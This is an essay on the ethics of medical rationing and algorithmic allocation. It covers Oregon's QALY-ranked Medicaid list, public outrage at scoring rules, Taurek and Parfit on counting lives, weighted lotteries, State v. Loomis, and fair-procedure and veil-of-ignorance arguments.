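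Suppose a transplant costs $100,000 and has a 50% chance of saving a child. The same money could pay for earlier treatment of 2,000 other people, reducing each person's risk of death by one in 1,000. On average, the transplant saves half a life and the earlier treatment saves two. Nobody could identify the people saved by earlier treatment, but without it their deaths would be as real as the child's.

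The rule of rescue gives less guidance when everyone on a waiting list is identifiable. The other patients who might have received Sarah Murnaghan's lungs were also identifiable people in danger. The public knew only about her, but that was not a reason to prefer her.

The psychologist Joshua Greene goes further than Sunstein. In *Beyond point-and-shoot morality* (2014), he argues that moral psychology favours certain forms of consequentialism, the view that an act is right because of its results. He compares the mind to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode, an analogy he explains at length on Edge. The automatic settings are emotional reactions, which are quick and usually work well. The manual mode is deliberate reasoning, which is slower but can deal with new kinds of problem. Greene thinks people should trust reasoning over emotion when a problem is unfamiliar, and that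 reasoning produces consequentialist judgements.

Dale (2020), in *Neurons and normativity*, criticises the notion of unfamiliarity in this argument. The notion is hard to apply to triage, because a model that predicts five-year survival is new, but armies and hospitals have for centuries chosen whom to treat first.

More generally, an automatic reaction can still be correct. Kahneman and Sunstein (2005), in *Cognitive Psychology of Moral Intuitions*, attribute indignation mainly to intuition, which reflection may or may not override. A young patient's anger at the British liver score may well come from intuition at first, but the score does ignore every year of survival after the fifth.

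Sunstein accepts that moral errors are harder to prove than factual ones. Opponents of utilitarianism can also reply that maximising total welfare is itself a heuristic that usually works but sometimes fails.

### Anger as a cost

Public anger can also change the outcome. Suppose a new allocation rule adds 3% to the life-years gained from each organ, but donations fall by 2.9%. The total is then 1.03 × 0.971, or almost exactly 1, so the gain has disappeared. More generally, if a rule raises the benefit per organ by a fraction *g*, the fall in donations that cancels it is

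*g* / (1 + *g*)

A 10% gain followed by a fall of less than about 9.1% still leaves a net gain. Counting these losses is part of maximising the expected outcome, because a service that left them out would miscalculate it.

The evidence for such losses is weak in the cases described so far. In the British liver survey, 10.5% of respondents said that AI would make them less likely to donate. If 28% of that group withheld organs they would otherwise have given, donations would fall by 2.9%. But they were only predicting their own behaviour, and the question was about AI, not about how to rank patients.

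Organ donations fell in Germany after the public learned in 2012 that doctors at several transplant centres had falsified records to move their patients up the liver waiting list. The number of deceased donors fell from 1,200 in 2011 to 876 in 2013. But donations had already started to fall before the scandal, and people were angry that doctors had broken the rules. They might react differently to a rule that everyone follows but many dislike.

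There is even less evidence about other kinds of cooperation. Some people warned in the LYFT debate that kidney patients with low scores might stop dialysis, but that was only a prediction. Bodenheimer reports that doctors in Oregon occasionally recorded a diagnosis that Medicaid covered when the patient's real one wasn't covered, but he does not say how often.

A service might not notice a fall in donor numbers large enough to cancel its gains. In a country with about 1,500 donors a year, a 2.9% fall is 44 donors, and the number could easily vary by about 40 from year to year by chance. Detecting the effect would take several years of data, or a comparison between regions with and without the new rule.

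Public outrage may delay a rule or get it repealed. If a strict rule would gain 3% and a milder one 2%, the milder rule is better on average once the strict one has more than a one-in-three chance of being repealed before it achieves anything. Oregon passed its health plan in 1989 but could not start it until February 1994, partly because of objections to how it ranked treatments.

Counting public anger only as a harm to be avoided unfairly gives the most weight to whoever can do the most damage. If enough donors refused to let their organs go to patients of another race, giving in to them could have the best expected outcome. Patients on the waiting list have the most to lose, but they can't apply the same pressure because they have no organs to withhold. Giving in might also encourage other groups to make threats.

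### Oregon's computed list

Oregon wanted to extend Medicaid to everyone below the poverty line and pay for this by covering fewer treatments. An 11-member commission had to rank the treatments, and the legislature would then decide how far down the list it could afford to go. According to Perry and Hotze (2011), Oregonians learned of a first list of about 2,000 procedures on the morning of 2 May 1990.

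The commission ranked each treatment by

*C* / (*NB* × *D*)

where *C* is its cost, *NB* the average improvement in quality of life, and *D* the number of years the improvement lasts. The result is the cost of one QALY, and treatments with the lowest cost came first. Doctors estimated how patients would be five years later with and without treatment, and a telephone survey of 1,001 residents supplied the value of each state of health.

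Terdal (2024), in *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List*, reprints a 1992 evaluation by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, which works through the example of surgery for children with chronic ear infections:

| State after five years | Value | Without surgery | With surgery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect health | 1.000 | 50% | 91% |
| Ear pain or trouble hearing | 0.783 | 10% | 3% |
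| Trouble learning or thinking, and limited recreation | 0.571 | 25% | 5% |
| Dead | 0 | 15% | 1% |
| Average value | | 0.721 | 0.962 |

The improvement is 0.241. Over 69 years that makes about 16.6 QALYs, so surgery costing $1,500 comes to about $90 per QALY.

The death rate of 15% looks much too high for ear infections. The commission later classed the condition as nonfatal, although its own rule counted a condition as fatal if at least 1% of untreated patients died. If the children listed as dead were counted as perfectly healthy, the improvement would fall to 0.101 and the cost per QALY would rise to about $215. One doubtful estimate could therefore more than halve a treatment's apparent cost per QALY and move it far up the list.

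The survey values were also odd. Headaches or dizziness reduced the value of a person's health by 0.305, but needing help to eat or use the toilet reduced it by only 0.106. The survey asked about symptoms one at a time but about physical limitations in combination, so the two kinds of value were not really comparable.

The commissioners themselves rejected the list. DiPrete and Coffman, who both worked on the plan for the state, write in *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon* that the list conflicted with the judgement of every commissioner, doctor or not. They say the formula favoured cheap, effective treatments for minor problems, such as teeth pushed out of line by thumb-sucking, over moderately effective treatments for very serious conditions. In their view, the formula could measure the cost of curing a condition but not the importance of treating it.

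David Hadorn, a doctor, argued in *JAMA* in 1991 that cost-effectiveness conflicted with the rule of rescue, the duty people feel to save a life in danger. Oregon's list of treatments, ranked by cost-effectiveness, put tooth caps above surgery for ectopic pregnancy, which can be fatal, and splints for a painful jaw above removal of an inflamed appendix. On this reading, the formula had the wrong aim because it ignored that duty.

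In an imaginary case that supports Hadorn, a $50 dental device gives half a QALY and a $6,000 life-saving operation gives 36. The device ranks higher because it costs $100 per QALY and the operation costs $167, although the operation does 72 times as much for its patient. The ranking is consistent, since $6,000 would buy 120 devices, which would give 60 QALYs in total. Even with better data, many people would still rather save the life.

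But Oregon's data were bad, so its list was a poor test of whether people reject cost-effectiveness. *Oregon's Medicaid Ranking and Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs, Meyer and colleagues, 1996) compared four versions of the list with the state's own data and with published economic studies.

| List | Correlation with Oregon's data | Correlation with published studies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1990 | +0.99 | −0.08 |
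| 1991 | +0.06 | +0.39 |
| 1992 | −0.05 | +0.25 |
| 1993 | −0.03 | +0.24 |

The computer followed its instructions almost perfectly in 1990, but the list it produced was unrelated to economists' published findings. The commission's chair had expected to work quickly from computerised data until he realised that most of the necessary figures did not exist, according to CancerNetwork's *Oregon implements plan using prioritized list medical services*. The later lists, which relied more on human judgement, were somewhat closer to the published studies. This is modest evidence that the commissioners' dismay improved the list even by the standard of cost-effectiveness.

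The survey may also have asked the wrong question. *Individual utilities are inconsistent with rationing choices* (1996) found that people's ratings of how bad a condition is do not match their choices about whom to treat, and offers this as a partial explanation of why Oregon's list failed. But people's answers to rationing questions were not consistent enough to replace the ratings.

### The list that replaced it

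For the 1991 list, the commission sorted treatments into 17 categories and ranked the categories, with treatments that prevent death and bring full recovery at the top. It ordered the treatments within each category by their benefit, then went through the list line by line and moved items by hand. The final list had 709 lines, and the legislature agreed to pay for the first 587.

The Office of Technology Assessment found that these corrections moved 24% of the treatments it could check by at least 100 lines. They gave coverage to about 30 treatments and removed it from 30. By the time the plan took effect three years later, commissioners had adjusted about 75% of the lines by hand, according to the *2006 Biennial Review of the Prioritized List*.

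Bodenheimer points out that Oregon's plan caused outrage even though it would insure more people, while other states had removed thousands of families from Medicaid with little protest. He attributes the difference to Oregon's open rationing of care. This fits Sunstein's account better than the idea that anger is evidence of harm, because a family with no insurance is usually worse off than one whose insurance excludes a few treatments.

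By 1997 the plan had added more than 100,000 people to Medicaid, and serious complaints about the list were hard to find. One reason was that most treatments below the line did little good. Another was that 87% of members belonged to health plans that could pay for excluded treatments if they chose. In practice, the rule of rescue still applied to some patients. For example, one of these plans approved a $75,000 transplant for a nine-year-old with a brain tumour, although the treatment was unproven and below the line.

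### Prejudice, wording and a doctor's signature

Correcting a formula by hand can also introduce prejudice. A liver transplant for alcoholic cirrhosis would have ranked 263rd on the 1991 list by category and benefit alone. The commissioners moved it down to 690th, too low to be covered. They left transplants for other kinds of cirrhosis at 366th and raised acne treatment from 596th to 392nd. Some people at the public meetings had wanted low priority for illnesses caused by drinking or drugs.

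The federal health department rejected the plan in August 1992. It found "no medical underpinning" for treating the two kinds of cirrhosis differently, and it objected to the telephone survey because people without a disability tend to underestimate the quality of life of those who have one. Replacing the survey's values with a constant would have moved more than 50 treatments by at least 50 lines on the list, and one by 161.

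Bodenheimer calls the grounds for the rejection "somewhat questionable" and notes that some Oregonians suspected an electoral motive. The remedy was awkward, because the commission had to drop the survey and rely more on its own judgement. DiPrete and Coffman say this brought many of the public's values back into the list. Bodenheimer reports that 85% of the items ended up in almost the same place.

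The public meetings did not represent the people who would depend on the list. Two-thirds of attendees were health care providers, and only 5% were on Medicaid. A commission that wants to learn from public anger has to check who is expressing it.

Anger can also depend on wording. Tversky and Kahneman asked people about a disease expected to kill 600. Most preferred a programme that would save 200 people for certain to a gamble that might save everyone or nobody. When the certain programme was described as one in which 400 people would die, most preferred the gamble. Sunstein describes a similar effect with age. People reject a policy that counts an older person as worth much less than a younger one, but many would save 100 young people rather than 105 old ones. Campaigners for or against a life-years formula could therefore produce much of the reaction they want by choosing how to describe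 it.

Organised anger can still be justified. The well-organised charities that campaigned about the British liver score identified a real gap in what it takes into account.

Suppose one scoring rule in ten has a serious fault, and that 80% of the faulty rules and 40% of the sound ones provoke anger. Out of 100 rules, 8 faulty ones and 36 sound ones would then provoke anger, so a rule that provokes anger has about an 18% chance of being faulty (8 ÷ 44). That is nearly twice the original 10%, so the rule is worth checking, but it is still probably sound.

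Suppose hospitals add a doctor's signature to every decision without changing any of the decisions. Most people in Bigman and Gray's experiment wanted a doctor to decide with a computer's advice, so the signature might well calm them. If it halved the share of rules that cause an outcry, among faulty and sound rules alike, 60% of the faulty rules would cause none, up from 20%. Adding the signature would be worse than doing nothing, because every fault would still harm patients and faults would be harder to find.

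A record of overrides, like the one Meehl proposed, would only partly show whether doctors are really reviewing the software's decisions. If they sign 10,000 decisions and change three, they may be approving whatever the software produces, or the software may nearly always be right. To find out which, a hospital could give a sample of the same cases to doctors who can't see the software's score, then compare their decisions with the signed ones and with the patients' outcomes.

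### When each view is useful

Anger is most useful as evidence when people complain about a particular result rather than about computers in general, because a commission then has specific figures to check. It can check them without first deciding whether the public's moral views are correct. For example, anyone who had asked why ear surgery ranked so high could have found the 15% death rate.

Counting anger against a rule is useful when a service can measure what people do. A fall in organ donations in the regions that use a new rule would be a good reason to soften it, unless the people withholding organs were demanding something unjust. Without such data, officials can use the possibility of a fall to justify almost any concession.

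The service has good reason to discount public anger when the figures are sound and the objection disappears once people hear the same policy described differently. It should then keep the policy and publish an estimate of how many deaths the policy prevents.

A 60-year-old may understand a life-years formula, accept its predictions, have no intention of withholding an organ, and still think it wrong that a younger patient gets the kidney instead. Rewording the policy or improving the data would not remove that objection. The transplant service has to decide whether the objection is right, and it can't do that by counting the people who share it.

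## Do individuals have claims that limit optimisation, whatever the public feels?

A 60-year-old who accepts every figure in a life-years formula but still objects to it is making a claim about what the transplant service owes each patient. If that claim is sound, it holds even when nobody is angry. Philosophers and lawyers have defended several such claims. Some argue that benefits to different people cannot be added together, or that everyone in need should have some chance of treatment. Others argue that institutions must judge people as individuals or give them a fair procedure.

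### Whether the numbers count

Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, imagines six people who will die without a drug. One of them, David, needs the whole supply, and each of the others needs a fifth of it. Most people think the drug's owner should save the five. Taurek would toss a coin to give each of the six a 50% chance of surviving, and would do the same if the choice were between David and 50 people.

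Taurek thinks that if someone told David that five deaths are worse than one, David could fairly ask, "Worse for whom?" David would lose as much as any of the five, and nobody would lose five lives. If six equally valuable objects were in a fire and Taurek could save either five of them or the sixth, he would save the five, because together they are worth more to him. But a person's death matters to him because of what that person loses, and these losses do not combine into a larger loss that anyone suffers.

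If Taurek is right, a hospital has no reason to prefer a rule that saves 60 people to one that saves 30 others, and adding up life-years across patients makes no sense.

In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit (1978) replies that people already add up harms within one life. Fifty headaches can be worse for someone than one migraine. If fifty people have one headache each, the total suffering is about the same, even though nobody feels all of it. Parfit also thinks that equal concern favours the larger group: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." David may keep his own drug because his own life is at stake, but a stranger with nothing to lose doesn't have that excuse.

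Someone can believe that numbers matter without believing that enough small benefits outweigh a large one. Parfit describes a view on which a person facing a much greater harm has a stronger claim than any number of people facing much smaller harms, but numbers still count when the harms are equal. Oregon's commissioners could have used this view to rank appendix surgery above jaw splints, however many splints the money would buy. It offers less protection to a patient who needs a ventilator, because everyone in that queue stands to lose their life, so the numbers count.

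Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon tried to show, without adding up people's claims, that the number of people saved matters. *What Is Wrong With Kamm and Scanlon's Arguments Against Taurek* (Doggett, 2009) explains their reasoning with three people. Alan needs all of a medicine, while Bob and Christine need half each. If only Alan and Bob were in danger, the reasons for saving them would balance, and a rescuer could save either. Christine's need then breaks the tie in favour of saving her and Bob. Scanlon argues that if the rescuer could still choose Alan, Christine could complain that her presence had made no difference.

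Doggett answers that it does make a difference on Taurek's view, because the rescuer may now save Christine, and must save her if he saves Bob.

Kamm also argues that saving Bob and Christine is better than saving only Bob, and that saving only Bob is exactly as good as saving only Alan, so saving the two must be better than saving Alan. Muñoz (2024), in *Each Counts for One*, replies that Taurek can deny that saving Bob is exactly as good as saving Alan. Neither life is worth more than the other, but that does not make them interchangeable in the way two banknotes are. Muñoz also compares the dispute to voting, where majority rule and unanimity rule both treat voters equally, so equality alone cannot settle whether the larger group should win. Muñoz finds Taurek's view close to incredible but suspects that no neutral argument can refute it.

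Even if the tie-breaking argument works, it supports saving more lives, not more life-years. In the first section's example, always treating patient A instead of patient B meant 20 more survivors but 950 fewer years of life. If each survivor under one policy is balanced against a survivor under the other, 20 remain on A's side, so the argument favours treating A. To justify treating B, a hospital would have to show that someone who stands to lose 45 years has a much stronger claim than someone who stands to lose eight.

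### A chance for everyone

In 1990 the philosopher John Broome proposed a theory of fairness that explains why people often favour lotteries. Piller's *Treating Broome Fairly* explains that, in this theory, a claim is a duty owed to the person who would receive a good, and fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. If two patients have equal claims to one liver, the only perfectly fair result is that neither gets it. That would waste the liver, so the benefit of using it outweighs perfect fairness. A lottery preserves some fairness by giving both patients the same chance.

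Wintein and Heilmann (2024), in *How to be absolutely fair Part I*, think fairness itself forbids wasting resources that could help meet people's claims. In their example, Romeo owes Abram 20 and Benvolio 60 but has only 40. Paying them 5 and 15 is as proportional as paying them 10 and 30, but it withholds 20 from them for no reason.

When claims differ in strength, Broome suggests a weighted lottery, which gives the stronger claim a better chance. Suppose a treatment would raise A's chance of surviving the year by 0.5 and B's by 0.3, and that these gains measure the strength of their claims. Their chances of getting the treatment are then

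A: 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.3) = 62.5%

B: 0.3 / (0.5 + 0.3) = 37.5%

and the expected gain is

0.625 × 0.5 + 0.375 × 0.3 = 0.425

Always treating A would give 0.5. Over 100 such pairs, the lottery would therefore save seven or eight fewer lives than always treating A, and an even coin toss would save ten fewer.

More generally, if the larger gain is *a* and the smaller is *b*, a weighted lottery costs

*b*(*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b*)

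This loss is zero when the claims are equal and small when one is very weak, because the patient with the weaker claim then rarely wins. With two patients, it never exceeds about 17% of the larger gain. It can be greater with more patients. Adding C, whose gain is 0.2, lowers the expected gain to 0.38.

A hospital that uses a lottery must still choose an aim. If life-years measured the strength of claims, A's chance would fall to 23% and B's would rise to 77%. Similarly, Piller argues that younger patients have stronger claims if people have a claim to a reasonably long life, but not if they simply have a claim to treatment when they are ill.

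The philosopher Brad Hooker objects to weighted lotteries with a case in which one person needs a medicine to save their life and another needs it to save a little finger. Giving the second person even one chance in 1,000 seems wrong. Piller replies that Broome would not hold a lottery between such unequal claims. In *Kamm on fairness*, Broome (1998) argues that tossing a coin is the only fair way to choose between saving one person and saving five, but that you should save the five anyway, because the greater good outweighs the unfairness. So even on Broome's theory, the lives lost by holding a lottery may be a sufficient reason not to hold one.

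Fumagalli (2021) argues in *We Should Not Use Randomization Procedures to Allocate Scarce Life-Saving Resources* that patients' claims to a particular treatment usually differ in strength. People can have equally valuable lives without having equally strong claims to it. A weighted lottery is also harder to run than a ranking, because doctors need to know how much stronger one claim is, not only which is stronger.

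A better argument for lotteries is that predictions are unreliable. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) argues that fair allocation by machine learning often requires some randomness. According to MIT News, one reason is that a fixed ranking can repeat the same mistake in every decision. Suppose two patients would both gain 0.4, but a model estimates 0.41 for one and 0.39 for the other. A hospital that ranks patients by the model always treats the first. A weighted lottery treats the second 49% of the time and saves as many lives on average, because the real gains are equal.

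This would justify drawing lots only between patients whom the model cannot reliably tell apart. Fumagalli objects that supporters of this approach seldom specify how much screening should come before the draw. A service could set a margin based on the model's past errors. The British liver scheme already uses lots in a small way, drawing at random to decide which of its two lists gets a liver.

### Judging people by the records of others

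Eric Loomis brought the best-known legal challenge to a risk score. Police in Wisconsin arrested him in 2013 in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The COMPAS risk score rated him as likely to reoffend, and the judge cited this when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis appealed, partly because the company that made COMPAS kept its formula secret and partly because the score relied on what other people had done. He said he had a right to an individual sentence.

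In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence but restricted how judges may use risk scores. A judge may consider a score but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The judge must have independent reasons for the sentence. Reports containing a score must warn judges that it identifies groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals.

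A common reply to Loomis is that judges generalise too. A judge who expects an unemployed young man to reoffend is relying on imperfect memories of earlier defendants, probably fewer than a statistical model uses. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer defended generalisation along these lines in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). A right never to have one's future predicted from other people's records would rule out prognoses by doctors as well as by computers.

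In 2011 the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen proposed a more workable version of the claim, in which treating someone as an individual means using all the relevant information about them that is reasonably available, including statistics. On that view, a hospital bed system would need to let the treating doctor report a decisive fact that the form leaves out, and someone with the power to change the patient's priority would have to respond in time. If Rebeca Molina's doctors in Minas Gerais could see that she was dying but had no such way to report it, she had a legitimate complaint, even if the software had processed her test results correctly.

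Loomis also has a stronger case than most patients. Punishment is supposed to depend on what a person has done, and a defendant can choose not to reoffend, whereas giving a patient a poor prognosis does not imply blame. A judge can also shorten one sentence without lengthening another, but a surgeon who gives one patient a liver withholds it from someone else. If the Wisconsin rule applied to livers, doctors would need independent reasons for the order of patients. That would be close to British practice before 2018, when doctors chose the recipients and older patients were more likely to die waiting.

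### What a fair procedure would require

People who disagree about the right aim may still agree on a fair way to choose one. In 1997 the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin proposed "accountability for reasonableness", a set of four conditions for decisions that limit health care. The table applies them to the British liver score and to Core, the bed system in Minas Gerais.

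| Condition | British liver score | Core |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publicity: the institution publishes its decisions and the reasons for them | Explain the weights and the five-year limit in a form patients can follow | Publish how the software turns a patient's data into a priority |
| Relevance: fair-minded people would accept the reasons as relevant to meeting needs with limited resources | Defend the five-year limit on its merits, not by the lack of data when the scheme began | Show that each indicator reflects how urgently a patient needs a bed |
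| Revision and appeal: people can challenge decisions, and the institution changes them when it learns something new | Let patients appeal against their priority | Let treating doctors challenge a priority within hours |
| Enforcement: somebody makes sure the institution meets the other conditions | Have an outside body check compliance | Give prosecutors the figures they could not see |

Most of these changes would cause few deaths, and some might save lives by exposing mistakes. Appeals are the exception, because they take up doctors' time and can delay treatment. A committee could also meet all four conditions whether it chose to save the most lives or the most life-years.

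In *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (2018), Reuben Binns tries to establish which reasons are good enough to justify algorithmic decisions. He draws on public reason, the idea that people with power over others should justify their decisions by principles that all reasonable people could accept, whatever their religion or personal morality. He applies this test to algorithms' standards of evidence as well as their aims. A transplant service could defend saving more lives on this basis, but it would struggle to defend giving lower priority to former heavy drinkers who would do just as well as other patients, because that depends on a disputed view of what people deserve. Reasonable people also disagree about whether to save the most lives or the most life-years, so public reason probably can't settle that choice.

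A right to a human decision is more demanding. Since 2018, European Union data protection law has given people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions that are fully automated. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq examines four possible grounds for a right to have a human decide: accuracy, people's interest in participating and hearing reasons, individual treatment, and harm to society. Huq concludes that none of them supports a general right, and prefers an enforceable right to a well-calibrated machine decision. That right would have helped the British cancer patients whose scores depended on an outdated reference year, but it would not help a patient who had an accurate score and wanted a person to decide.

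The philosopher John Tasioulas has since argued that such a patient may have a valid objection. Even if a machine passed equally good sentences, a defendant would lose the chance to be judged by a fellow human who takes responsibility for the verdict. This seems right for punishment, which expresses blame, but it is less convincing for a waiting list, where a named committee could take responsibility for the ranking rule and answer questions about it.

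Human review at the end of the process may not satisfy such a right. In 2023 the European Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The ruling does not bind British courts, but the same reasoning would apply to the liver scheme. A surgeon reviews each offer, but patients ranked too low to get one have no such review. Reconsidering every patient for every liver would be impractical, but a person could review a patient's ranking on request or after a long wait without an offer.

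### Choosing a rule without knowing who you are

Supporters of maximisation can accept much of this but argue that a fair procedure might choose their rule. Suppose people had to agree on a rule behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own age, health or position. In the 1950s the economist John Harsanyi argued that rational people with an equal chance of being anyone would choose the rule that produced the highest average welfare.

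The earlier example of 100 ventilators for 200 patients, half with a 60% chance of surviving on one and half with a 30% chance, shows why this is attractive.

| Rule | Survivors | Chance behind the veil | Chance for a stronger patient | Chance for a weaker patient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treat the stronger patients | 60 | 30% | 60% | 0% |
| Draw lots | 45 | 22.5% | 30% | 15% |
| Equalise everyone's chance of survival | 40 | 20% | 20% | 20% |

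People who don't know which group they are in have the best chance under the first rule. A hospital could tell a weaker patient that this rule was best for everybody before anyone knew who would be ill. It would not have to claim that anyone's life is worth less.

Taurek accepts a version of this argument. He imagines islanders who jointly own a ship that will evacuate them if a volcano erupts. If nobody knows where they will be when it erupts, they could all agree to send the ship to the larger group, because this gives each person the best chance of rescue. The captain would then have a duty to follow the agreement. A public health service that everyone pays for is more like this ship than like a private supply of a drug, so even Taurek's view may allow it to save the most lives.

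But suppose a minority always lives at the southern end of the island. They would know they were paying the same as everyone else for a worse chance of rescue. Parfit answers that the others should pay the minority's share. That could partly compensate the minority. But people with lifelong disabilities are in a similar position, and a tax refund would be a poor substitute for a ventilator.

Age differs from disability because most people are young first and old later. A rule that favours younger patients could give everyone a similar advantage over a lifetime, whereas a rule that counts long-term survival would disadvantage some disabled people throughout their lives. This is a reason to treat complaints about age and disability differently, although people who are already old when the rule begins would get only its disadvantages.

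John Rawls, who made the veil of ignorance famous, rejected Harsanyi's conclusion. He thought people who did not know the odds would protect themselves against the worst position. In the ventilator example, the third rule gives the worst-placed patients the best possible chance, but it saves 20 fewer people than the first. Rawls designed this principle for the basic institutions of society, not for triage.

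The economist Peter Diamond raised a different objection in 1967, which Piller describes. If two patients would benefit equally, Harsanyi's theory implies that giving the treatment to one of them outright is as good as tossing a coin. Many people think the coin is fairer. A hospital can accept Diamond's point without saving fewer lives if it draws lots whenever expected benefits are equal.

Imagining that people would agree to an aim is not the same as getting their consent. Their imagined agreement may justify the aim, but it does not show who has the right to adopt it, and whoever adopts it still has a duty to publish their reasons.

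### Accepted without the right, resented with it

People can accept a decision made by someone who had no right to make it. German disability groups valued the triage rules that parliament passed in 2022, but the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament had no power to pass them. Patients might also trust a computed ranking because a doctor signed it, even if the doctor never checked it.

People can resent a decision that the decision-maker had the right to make. The German Disability Council condemned the court's ruling, although the court had clear authority. In 2013 supporters of Sarah Murnaghan's family resented Kathleen Sebelius's refusal to grant Sarah an exception to the lung transplant rules, but Sebelius had good reason to refuse because she had not heard the other patients' cases.

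Suppose the British transplant service adopts a new liver score through a lawful and open process, explains its reasons, hears appeals and lets outsiders check the results. A 30-year-old who waits longer under the new score may still believe that the service has no right to rank her. She would probably be wrong about that, but the score could still have the wrong aim.
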